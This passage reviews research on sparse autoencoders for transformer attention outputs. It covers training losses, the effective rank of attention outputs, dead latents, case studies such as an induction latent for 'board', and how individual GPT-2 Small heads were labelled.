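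Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed Kissane and colleagues in taking attention activations before the output projection, so their figures concern $z_{\text{cat}}$. In layer 20, at an L0 of 18.7, a standard SAE recovered 78.4% of the loss and a gated SAE recovered 86.6%. The standard design needed an L0 of 32.6 to reach 86.0%, even though it had 196,608 latents against the gated SAE's 131,072 to compensate for the extra compute used in gated training. The standard SAE also shrank its reconstructions substantially. At an L0 of 18.7, they had to be multiplied by 1.32 to minimise the squared error, while the gated SAE's needed almost no correction.

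The 2024 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small used the standard L1 penalty, so they probably understate activations. Much of their reconstruction error may come from this training method rather than from anything specific to attention.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained attention dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For the 42 layers of the 9B model, the widths are 16,384 and 131,072. The narrowest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion. There are no attention dictionaries for the 27B model, and only residual-stream SAEs go up to a million latents. The loss charges directly for the number of active latents instead of their total activation:

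$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z_{\text{cat}} - \hat z_{\text{cat}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. The penalty does not increase when an active latent gets stronger, so it no longer pushes the latent's activation down.

Lieberum and colleagues also changed how they measured quality. Their main measure is delta loss, the raw increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. They report the fraction of variance unexplained as well, which is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. An SAE that only outputs the average vector therefore scores 1, the same as having explained none of the variance.

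Delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for attention and MLP outputs, while unexplained variance was roughly similar at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that even a large error in one attention layer is small relative to the residual stream it is added to, so it has little effect on later layers. If so, a low delta loss is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured what an attention layer does. Unexplained variance is a better measure for studying the layer itself, though it counts errors that have no effect on the model.

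They also measured how the error changes over the course of a text, using a middle layer of the 9B model. For the attention SAE, the error starts near zero, climbs quickly over the first few tokens and is almost flat after about 100. The researchers speculate that attention matters most when there is plenty of earlier text to draw on. The 128-token sequences that Kissane and colleagues used are long enough to reach the flat part of this curve. But the curve comes from SAEs trained on longer sequences, so it doesn't show how well a dictionary trained on 128 tokens handles a source 500 tokens back.

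McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the approach to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google released these dictionaries in December 2025. The attention SAEs again read the joined head outputs before $W_O$. Each layer has widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with target L0s of 10 and 100, and four layers in each model have further versions with targets of 50 and 150. To hit a target $L^\star$, the team replaced the charge per latent with

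$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

which penalises too few active latents as well as too many. They also trained versions for the chat models, starting from the dictionaries for the base models and continuing on chat transcripts.

McDougall and colleagues repeat the finding from Gemma 2 that delta loss is higher for the residual stream, while unexplained variance is roughly comparable across sites. Their published curves are for residual-stream SAEs, so the suite is better evidence that the method can be applied to a 27B model than of how accurately it reconstructs attention outputs in that model.

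### How many directions attention outputs use

All of these dictionaries are trained on activations from before the output projection. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one that traced the IOI circuit) studied the layer's output after the projection and asked how many of the available dimensions that output actually uses.

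Their measure is the effective rank. One takes activation vectors from many tokens (they used 10 million), subtracts the mean, and computes the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which describe how widely the data spread along a series of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

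Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6, because most of the spread lies along one direction.

In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096, or 62%. Wang and colleagues give about 60% as the typical figure for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the effective rank out of 768 is 515 (67%) for the attention output, 703 (92%) for the MLP output and 656 (85%) for the residual stream. Their appendix contains two exceptions to this pattern, which they call universal. The residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output in Qwen3-4B (990 against 1,122) and in Qwen3-8B on computer code (2,000 against 2,410). Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every case they list.

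The attention output still has some variance in directions beyond its effective rank of 60%. In the same Llama layer, 74.7% of its singular values are larger than 1% of the largest one, compared with 100% at the other two sites. These weaker directions seem to matter little for prediction. Keeping only the top 39.1% of directions recovers 99% of the loss relative to zeroing the output, whereas the MLP output needs 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The zero baseline normally favors the residual stream in this comparison, because zeroing it usually does far more damage, which makes 99% easier to reach.

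Part of the unevenness comes from $W_O$. For any direction $e$ of length one in the layer's output, the variance splits into two factors:

$$\text{Var}(e^\top W_O z_{\text{cat}}) = \lVert v \rVert^2\, \text{Var}(\hat v^\top z_{\text{cat}}), \qquad v = W_O^\top e, \quad \hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

The variance factor on the right measures how much the heads' outputs vary along the matching direction in $z_{\text{cat}}$, and $\lVert v \rVert^2$ measures how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues plotted both factors and found that the largest singular values of the output follow the variation in $z_{\text{cat}}$, while the drop among the smallest is mainly due to $W_O$, which shrinks the already weak directions further.

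They plotted the effective rank of $z_{\text{cat}}$ layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B but gave no number. They interpret the plots as further evidence that $W_O$ compresses $z_{\text{cat}}$. The 60% figure therefore describes only the projected output and does not apply to the dictionaries of Kissane and colleagues or to Gemma Scope.

### Dead latents

The practical cost of low effective rank, according to Wang and colleagues, is dead latents, which they define as latents that never fire in 10 million tokens. They first noticed the connection in Llama Scope, an open suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B whose attention SAEs also sit after the projection. They then trained their own TopK SAEs there. With 32,768 latents, the share of dead ones was:

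| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead at L0 of 32 | Dead at L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs have more dead latents in every pair of rows, but effective rank cannot fully explain this. The residual streams after layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one has 45.7% dead latents and the other 0.3%. At an L0 of 128, the attention output of layer 23 has more dead latents than that of layer 15 despite its higher rank. Wang and colleagues say that they have found a correlation and that the cause is unresolved.

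Their proposed mechanism is a mismatch at the start of training. A new latent begins with a random direction, most of which lies where the attention output hardly varies. Its activations are then small, it rarely makes the top 50, and without being active it does not learn. Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting point:

1. Compute the singular vectors of a sample of activations and keep the top few hundred (768 out of 4,096 in most experiments).
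2. Draw random decoder vectors and project them onto the space that these singular vectors span.
3. Set each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector, and train as usual.

For layer 15 at an L0 of 50, starting in a subspace of directions in which the activations vary cut the number of dead latents from about 16,100 of 32,768 to 4. Starting in a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the gain depends on choosing those directions.

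Half the dictionary's latents had been dead, but reviving them reduced the normalised squared error by only about 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317. The increase in the model's loss fell from 0.0084 to 0.0078. The improved SAE's squared error was still large, although its reconstructions barely affected the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues describe the same gap between delta loss and unexplained variance.

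An older method adds a loss term to train dead latents. In layer 7 it left only 98 latents dead, compared with 5,308 for the new initialisation, but its reconstruction error was higher (0.298 against 0.289). This is another reason not to judge a dictionary by its number of dead latents alone.

In a dictionary of one million latents, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by combining the initialisation with SparseAdam, a variant of the standard Adam optimiser. At that size, the initialisation alone still left many latents dead, more than the extra loss term did. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for every parameter and continues to update it while a latent is inactive. When the latent next fires, the outdated average can cause a step large enough to leave it permanently dead. SparseAdam updates only the latents that were active.

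The benefit largely disappeared when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced their number, because the latents drifted out of the chosen subspace during the reduction. Gemma Scope's recipe raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 10,000 steps, so this initialisation might not help it much.

### Whether both sites yield the same latents

Kissane and colleagues expected the same latents before and after the projection $W_O$. If the reconstruction is perfect, so that $z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b$, then the layer's output is $\sum_i f_i\, W_O d_i + W_O b$. The vectors $W_O d_i$ therefore form a matching dictionary for the output, with the same latents active to the same degree.

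Real SAEs leave an error $\varepsilon$. An SAE trained before the projection minimises $\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$, while one trained after it minimises $\lVert W_O\, \varepsilon \rVert^2$. Suppose $W_O$ preserves lengths along one direction and shrinks another to a tenth. For an SAE on $z_{\text{cat}}$, representing equal variation along either direction reduces the squared error equally. For an SAE on the output, representing the second direction reduces it by only a hundredth as much, so at the same sparsity penalty the SAE will probably leave that direction out. The standard penalty on total activation also differs between the two sites, because $W_O$ changes the lengths of the decoder vectors, and rescaling them to length one changes the activations.

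Wang and colleagues' decomposition shows that $W_O$ stretches some directions more than others, so reconstructing $z_{\text{cat}}$ is not equivalent to reconstructing the attention output. They also found that no live latent in their output SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.15 or more with the directions in which the output barely varies. An SAE trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$ may still learn latents along the corresponding directions if the heads' outputs vary along them. Those latents would describe something the heads compute but the projection mostly discards.

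So the 2024 expectation is plausible for latents that account for a lot of variance on both sides of $W_O$, and doubtful for the rest. None of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would require training two SAEs on the same layer, one before $W_O$ and one after, then mapping the first SAE's decoder vectors through $W_O$ and matching them to the second's. It would also require repeating each training run with a different random seed, to measure how much the latents change with the seed alone.

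Dead latents offer some indirect evidence that the sites behave differently. In layers 6, 13 and 20 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs on $z_{\text{cat}}$ kept at least 79% of their latents alive whenever L0 was between 5 and 200, although they were four to six times as wide as the SAEs in the Llama table. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Rajamanoharan and colleagues resampled dead latents during training. Still, it gives no sign that dictionaries on $z_{\text{cat}}$ have dead latents on the scale that Wang and colleagues found after the projection.

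## What the latents respond to

An SAE can reconstruct its input accurately even if people can't interpret its latents, so researchers also read the texts on which the latents fire. Kissane and colleagues briefly examined a random sample of latents from every SAE they trained, and studied three latents from the two-layer model in detail.

### Ratings of random latents

Two of the authors served as raters. Between them they examined 30 randomly chosen live latents from each SAE, using a dashboard for each one. The dashboard contained the 20 excerpts on which the latent was most active, other excerpts drawn at random from lower activation levels, and the source tokens with the largest DFA. It also listed the latent's weight-based score for every head and its approximate direct effect on the logits:

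$$W_U W_O\, d_i$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, so the product has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The product is approximate because it leaves out the final normalisation and anything later layers do with the latent's output.

The raters set a fairly high bar. They looked for a clear pattern in all 20 top excerpts that also held throughout the random ones. In GPT-2 Small, 80% of the sampled latents passed on average, and the share in single layers ranged from 60% to 97%:

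| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged interpretable (%) | 97 | 87 | 97 | 77 | 97 | 80 | 77 | 70 | 60 | 77 | 80 | 63 |
| 95% interval, lower end | 82.2 | 69.3 | 82.8 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 50.6 | 40.6 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 43.9 |
| 95% interval, upper end | 99.9 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 90.1 | 99.9 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 85.3 | 77.3 | 90.1 | 92.3 | 80.1 |

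The figure was 83% for the two-layer model and 66% for layer 6 of Gemma-2B.

The raters judged 18 of the 30 latents sampled from layer 8 to be interpretable, which puts the lower bound of the exact 95% confidence interval at 40.6%. Intervals this wide are too imprecise for ranking neighbouring layers, but pooling the layers shows a trend. The raters accepted about 89% of the latents from layers 0 to 5 and 71% of those from layers 6 to 11. With about 180 latents in each group, sampling alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Latents in later layers may be less coherent, or they may follow patterns too abstract to spot on a dashboard. Kissane and colleagues expected to have missed some of these abstract patterns.

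The intervals don't account for mistakes by the raters, who were judging their own method. The percentages also leave out dead latents, defined here as those that never fired in 100,000 inputs. Excluding them is sensible because they never turn up in an analysis, but about 24% of the latents in the two-layer model's dictionary were dead, so the 83% of live latents judged interpretable make up only about 63% of the whole dictionary. The sample also counts every latent equally, however often it fires. A latent that fires on one token in 100 turns up 1,000 times as often as one that fires on one in 100,000, so the interpretable share of the twenty or so latents active on a typical token could be quite different from 80%.

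Rajamanoharan and colleagues used more raters and did not tell them which SAE a latent came from. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, answering yes, maybe or no. The latents came from $z_{\text{cat}}$, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the ratings did not differ significantly between these sites (p = 0.92). The study therefore found no evidence that attention outputs are harder to interpret, but it was small, and because of a technical problem, raters knew when they were looking at Gemma's attention latents. There was also some evidence that the raters judged differently from one another.

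*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, later repeated the exercise on Gemma 2 9B. Five people gave 405 ratings across 81 SAEs, a third of them trained on attention outputs, and found gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. Gemini Flash, a language model, also wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted the latent's activations from it. The predictions were much worse for an SAE with random weights than for trained SAEs, though still better than chance.

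Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a different control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia transformers with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs got automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. One possible reason is that even a random network preserves information about the identity of each input token, so a latent can respond to a single token without any learned computation. Kissane and colleagues had no such control. Many latents in the first few layers of GPT-2 Small respond to single tokens, so the high ratings there are weak evidence that the SAEs have found something the attention layers learned to do.

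### The "board" latent

A random network would be much less likely to produce the latent that Kissane and colleagues studied most closely. It comes from the second attention layer of the two-layer model, and they interpreted it as "'board' is next by induction". If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black" again, the latent fires on the second "black". It should also fire when any other token that "board" has followed appears again.

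To test this, they wrote a simple proxy program that marks every token where "board" would come next by induction, and compared its marks with the latent's activations. A latent is specific if it fires only where the interpretation predicts, and sensitive if it fires in all of those places. The "board" latent was very specific at high activations, but at low activations it also fired on a lot of text that the proxy had not marked.

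To test sensitivity, the researchers searched a million tokens and found 68 places that the proxy had marked but where the latent did not fire. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" would have been a poor prediction in each, often because another token was a stronger candidate by induction. In one published example, a block of program code, "on" comes before "Board" once and then before "Challenge", "Offer" and several other words. The latent should stay off in such cases if it represents the model's expectation of "board". However, the researchers explained the misses after seeing them, and calculating a miss rate would also require the number of times the pattern occurred.

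Two other interpretations would also fit many of the top excerpts:

- The latent might fire on any induction, whatever the next token is. The researchers ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated several times, where every token can be predicted by induction, and the latent fired only where "board" was next.
- It might fire whenever the model expects "board", for whatever reason. They wrote sentences such as "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" without having seen it. The latent stayed off. When they added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, it fired.

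These are good tests because each alternative explanation predicts that the latent would fire in a place where it didn't. But they use only a few artificial texts, so they provide little evidence of how often the latent fires for other reasons in ordinary text.

The latent's effects also fit the interpretation. It raises the logit of "board" more than that of any other token. The researchers also removed the latent from the SAE's reconstruction wherever it fired in 10 million tokens and measured the increase in next-token loss. Places where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase. In this model, an attention latent in the second layer can affect the logits directly or through the MLP that follows. The direct route mattered more. "Board" accounted for 84% of the loss increase when they cut only that route, and 55% when they cut only the route through the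 MLP.

DFA over 10 million tokens attributed 94% of the variance in the latent's activation to head 1.6, with variance measured as the sum of squared contributions. This head behaves as an induction head on repeated random tokens. Most of the variance came from earlier "board" tokens, and their share exceeded 99.9% for activations above 5. The head also attended mostly to "board" when the latent was active.

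To look for the previous-token head that induction relies on, the researchers took a text in which the latent fired because of "motherboard" and changed the first occurrence to "chalkboard", which removes the pattern. They then swapped the outputs of individual first-layer heads between the two runs. The latent needed the output of head 0.2, which attends to the previous token, at the first "board" in order to fire. Few latents of any kind have an interpretation with this much independent support.

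### An automatic search for induction latents

The researchers had no reason to think "board" was special, so they looked for similar latents for other tokens. They started with every latent in the same SAE whose weight-based score for head 1.6 was at least 0.6. This threshold is strict. If the layer's other seven heads share the rest of the score equally, head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the decoder vector's squared length. Even so, 586 latents qualified, about 5% of the live ones.

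Each candidate then had to pass a behavioural test:

1. Find the token B whose logit the latent raises most.
2. Take 200 random texts that contain B.
3. Check that the latent stays off on the token A just before the first B, and that it fires on A when the pair AB occurs again.

A latent passed if it behaved as expected more than 60% of the time. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed. Among 500 control latents with a score below 0.1 for head 1.6, only 3 passed.

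The gap between 77% and 0.6% shows that latents written by this head behave differently, and that latents with other functions rarely pass by accident. The test doesn't give a full count of induction latents. Head 1.4 also behaves partly like an induction head, and a latent divided between the two heads could miss the 0.6 threshold. The test also did not use DFA to confirm that the information came from the earlier B. Kissane and colleagues called it a crude proof of concept and expected both false positives and false negatives. In a similar search on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they required a score of at least 0.5 for induction head 6.9. Of 158 candidates, 117 passed, and none of the controls did.

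The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and induction can predict any of them as the next token. The 450 induction latents that passed cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. Covering all of it would take about 50,000 latents for induction alone, three times the size of the two-layer model's dictionary. Even the widest GPT-2 Small dictionaries would have no room for other latents if they held that many. Kissane and colleagues warned that SAEs for larger models might have to be extremely wide if attention layers have several families with one latent per token.

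Part of this difficulty comes from the form of the SAE. An induction head applies one rule to whatever token it finds, but each latent can write only one direction. An SAE therefore needs many latents to represent a head that copies many different tokens, and nothing in the dictionary marks those latents as instances of one rule. The researchers had to recognise the family and write a search for it.

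### Latents that track context

The other two case studies concern latents that represent the text so far instead of predicting a particular token. One fires inside questions that begin with "Which". Kissane and colleagues class it as a local context latent, one that is active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question mark or a closing bracket. The other fires in text about pets. They class it as a high-level context latent because it stays active for most of the remaining text, with no obvious endpoint.

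For the "Which" latent, the proxy marked the first ten tokens after "Which", stopping early at punctuation. At high activations the latent again agreed well with the proxy. All the apparent errors at activations between 2 and 4 were questions with a lowercase "which", so they were errors in the proxy. The latent's main direct effect is to raise the logits of question marks, as expected if it tracks unfinished questions.

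The "board" latent depends almost entirely on one head, but three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in the "Which" latent. All three mainly move information from "Which" tokens. Across all heads, these tokens explain more than half of the variance, and over 95% when the activation is above 2. But in one text with two "Which" questions, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent "Which", while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. It is therefore unclear whether the heads perform the same function or slightly different ones whose results add up.

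The pets latent is simpler to explain. The researchers' proxy marked every token that came after a word from a list that included "dog", "pet" and "canine". At high activations, the latent is highly specific to such text, and it raises the logits of similar words. Its top head, 1.1, attends heavily to earlier pet words, which explain most of the variance, and more than 90% of it when the activation is above 2.

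This suggests that one attention head could track a topic simply by attending to earlier words on that topic and bringing their information forward to the current token. It can repeat this at every later token, so it needs no running record of the topic. Such a latent needn't represent what the whole passage is about. It may detect little more than the presence of a pet word, and because the proxy uses the same criterion, the test can't distinguish these possibilities. The paper also doesn't report how many cases the "Which" and pets latents miss, so the evidence for them is mostly about specificity.

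### More families in GPT-2 Small

The researchers found induction latents and both kinds of context latent again in GPT-2 Small, along with families they had not seen in the smaller model. They had not checked every latent in that model, but the new families turned up quickly in random samples from GPT-2 Small.

Many latents in layer 3 fire on a token that has already appeared. DFA distinguishes them from induction latents because their main source is the earlier occurrence of the same token, not the token after it. Their decoder weights are large for head 3.0, a known duplicate-token head.

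In layer 9, one latent fires after the number 16 and raises the logit of 17. Its weights depend heavily on the successor head 9.1. The excerpts that activate it most strongly include numbered lists, where 17 does come next, and a report about suspects "aged 16 to 43". The latent raises 17 there too, although an age range could end at almost any higher number. So a label like "16 came before, add 1" describes what the latent does, but the latent also fires where the text isn't counting.

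The later layers also contain latents that strongly raise the logit of one name, such as "James", when that name has appeared earlier. Heads 9.9 and 9.6, both known name-movers, have the highest scores. The researchers found so many of these latents in their small samples that they thought name moving might account for a surprisingly large part of what late attention layers do. By contrast, earlier occurrences of "paper" activate a layer 10 latent that lowers the logit of that word. Its top head is 10.7, the copy-suppression head.

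All of these families match known head types. But Kissane and colleagues were surprised by a layer 9 latent that predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half". This prediction seems to require a logical AND, which they would have expected an MLP to compute, because the current words must be "and a" and a number must come before them.

Attention can perform a limited form of AND. A head's attention score depends on both the current token and the earlier one, so a head could attend strongly only when the current token is "a" and a number appears shortly before it. The number's value vector could then activate the latent. The published evidence does not establish that GPT-2 Small does this.

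### Weak activations

In all three case studies, low activations were more likely to occur on text that didn't fit the latent's description. Kissane and colleagues offer several explanations. Some of the "board" latent's apparent errors were looser cases of induction that the proxy had missed. The dictionary is also too small for everything the model represents, so a concept without its own latent may weakly activate several others. And if the model stores concepts along overlapping directions, some interference between them is unavoidable.

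Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the standard SAE design makes the problem worse. Raising its threshold removes false activations but also reduces every true one by the same amount, so training settles on a compromise that lets through some weak false activations. These add little to the sparsity penalty because they are small. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this trade-off. The researchers based this argument on a toy model and had not tested it on real SAEs, but it gives a reason to expect fewer weak false activations in newer dictionaries.

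Weak activations may not matter much for prediction. Following Bricken and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues weighted each activation of the "board" latent by its strength and found that most of the total came from "board" induction. This supports the label as a description of the latent's main function. But a weak activation on a particular token is still little evidence that "board" induction is happening there.

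### What example texts leave out

A dashboard built from texts that activate a latent cannot show which similar texts fail to activate it. The count of 68 misses measured these failures for one latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated the check for thousands of latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, though only in residual-stream SAEs. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating excerpts, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent.

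They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the generated texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor generated texts do not explain these failures, because people who compared the failed texts with real activating excerpts, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of them indistinguishable in content, against 83% for real excerpts. Sensitivity was also lower on average in wider dictionaries, which is a problem if attention SAEs need to be very wide to cover induction. The same rates may not hold for $z_{\text{cat}}$, but there too, readable top excerpts do not show that a latent fires reliably on similar text.

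In attention layers, one cause of such failures is competition for attention. In one of their single-head dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer latent that fires on "com" at the end of web addresses. It stays off for addresses that contain "twitter", although its top excerpts suggest that it responds to URLs in general. In this head, the latent activates because "com" attends to "://". When the address contains "twitter", "com" attends to that even more strongly, which leaves less attention for "://", and "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the latent.

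Friedman and colleagues use the term "absence rule" for cases where a latent fires only if a certain token is missing. They found signs of such rules in more than a quarter of the latents even in the first layer. Among texts that contained the right pair of tokens for a latent, between 5% and 25% also contained a distracting token, and the latent was less active in these texts on average. To check that the distracting token was responsible, they added one to four copies of it to the beginning of texts that activated a latent. The activation fell further with each copy.

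Some latents also depend on how often a word occurs. One in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. A rater who saw its top excerpts would probably label it "text about games", which is true of every excerpt but leaves out how often the word appears.

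## What each head in GPT-2 Small appears to do

Latents describe the output of a whole layer. To study individual heads, Kissane and colleagues took, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, the ten latents in its layer with the highest weight-based scores for that head. Robert Krzyzanowski, a co-author, then looked through the dashboards for each set of ten and noted whether the latents had anything in common.

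Head 8.1 appears to copy prepositions. For each of its top ten latents, DFA traces the activation to an earlier preposition, such as "with", "from", "for" or "to", and the latent raises the logit of that same preposition. Kissane and colleagues list 8.1 as a new type of head. Working upwards from layer 0, Krzyzanowski found 39 heads with surprising groups of latents that he had not seen in any earlier head.

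Krzyzanowski mostly did not know which heads other researchers had already studied, so where his labels match theirs, the agreement is better evidence than if he had looked for it. He did know the common types of head, however. His sample was ten latents for each of 144 heads, or at most 1,440 of the 344,000 latents in the 12 SAEs (about 0.4%).

### From single words to concepts and back

The latents become more abstract up to layer 9 and less so after that:

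| Layers | Typical latents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, pairs of adjacent tokens, fragments of names | "of"; whatever follows "S"; words beginning with "un-" |
| 4–6 | Families of related verbs, characterisations, induction | "want to" and "going to"; "the same X" |
| 7–8 | Reasoning and justification, compound phrases, time and distance | "just because"; "either A or B" |
| 9 | Specific concepts | What is happening to time; actions done to eyes |
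| 10 | Physical properties, counterfactuals, tense | "full" and "hard"; "would have" |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, completions of common pairs | Capital letters |

These are the groups that stood out in each layer. Latents for single tokens, web addresses and simple contexts such as news articles kept appearing in later layers.

Some of this trend follows from the architecture. In layer 0, each value vector depends on just one token and its position, so a head has little information beyond individual words. Only one MLP follows the layer 11 heads before the model computes its logits, so the model has little opportunity to use an abstract concept from them. A head there may be most useful when it makes a small correction to the next-word prediction.

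The trend is one reader's impression, but a measurement by Friedman and colleagues supports part of it. For every head in the same model, they sampled 100 latents from that head's own SAE and tried to predict when each was active, using rules that paired an input feature at the current token with one at an earlier token. In higher layers, the rules generally worked less well and more of them were needed. This fits the rise in complexity, although they note that the dictionary they used for the inputs could also be the cause. The measurement does not confirm a return to simpler latents in the final layers.

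A method that uses only the model's weights gives different results for the early layers. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiply a head's OV circuit by the token embeddings on one side and the output matrix on the other. This gives every pair of tokens a score that estimates how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. They picked the 30 tokens that each head transforms most strongly, listed the top five outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of the heads in middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

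In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, early latents were among the easiest to interpret. The two results are compatible because the table is informative only if a head's output already points towards words the model might predict. Early heads often write information for later layers instead, and the texts that activate a latent can reveal that information even when the latent's effect on the logits is meaningless.

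### Heads with a recognisable role

For some heads, nearly all of the top ten latents fell into one group:

| Head | Apparent role | Latents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Duplicate token | 9 of 10 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 8 of 10 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 10 of 10 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 10 of 10 |
| 7.9 | Reasoning and justification, as in "of which" or "just because" | 8 of 10 |
| 8.1 | Copying prepositions | 10 of 10 |
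| 11.4 | Copying a single letter | 9 of 10 |

Induction appeared in heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Krzyzanowski described 7.2 as non-standard, and 5.1 seems to need a longer stretch of repeated text than 5.5. The other heads in layers 5 and 6 were harder to interpret than those in most layers. The raters had found most individual latents in these two layers readable, so it was probably hard to find a connection among the ten latents of each head.

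Heads 0.9 and 11.3 appear to track long stretches of context. The latents for 0.9 respond to formats such as headlines and lists. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the context information in 11.3, the last layer's context head, might help the model adjust its confidence, but they did not test this. Head 1.8 also had context latents, but its label is weaker because those latents had very low weight-based scores and belong largely to other heads.

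Research that did not use SAEs provides a check on several labels. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) started from the head classes in the 2022 study of indirect object identification and extended two of them with their own scores. Their labels agree with the survey on 4.11, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10. The 2022 study had listed 0.10 as a duplicate-token head, but when Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the measurement, they replaced it with 0.5, which had the highest score. Krzyzanowski had also labelled 0.5 a duplicate-token head, based on its latents.

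They also found evidence in the weights for how the model uses head 4.11. Each head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from another such subspace. To compare two of these, Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, found by matching the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, then the next closest at right angles to the first, and so on. The score is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space score about 5.3 on average. Head 4.11's output subspace overlaps strongly with the subspaces from which induction heads compute their keys, as expected if it supplies them with the identity of the previous token. It also overlaps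 with the key subspaces of many other heads, so the model may use this information for more than induction.

For other heads, the labels differ between studies. Yamagiwa and colleagues list 7.9 among the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in the indirect object task, and 11.3 as a backup name-mover, a head that takes over copying a name when researchers disable the usual name-movers. Head 0.1 is a duplicate-token head in the 2022 study, but its six highest-ranked latents in the survey all concern the word "of". The survey describes 4.7 as a weak duplicate-token head, while Yamagiwa and colleagues call it an "Identity Head" and find that its output reaches many later heads.

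These labels can both be right, because the indirect object task tests what a head does with one kind of sentence, whereas the top ten latents come from a dictionary trained on varied web text. Krzyzanowski found no sign of the indirect object role in the latents of some heads known to take part in that task, possibly because the role is a minor one for those heads. If both labels are right for a head such as 7.9, it has at least two roles, and neither method found both.

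### How many heads have a single role

Krzyzanowski sorted the heads by how well their ten latents fitted together:

| Top ten latents | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The claim that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic comes from subtracting the first row from the total, which leaves 130 of 144 heads, or 90.3%. If heads with one or two exceptions also count as having a single role, the figure falls to 84.7%.

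Kissane and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated latent among the ten is enough to show that a head has a second role, but that a head with ten related latents could still have a second role that appears further down the ranking. However, an unrelated latent shows a second role only if it is real and the annotator read it correctly. The researchers themselves mention that an SAE can learn misleading latents and that some patterns may be too abstract to recognise from a small sample.

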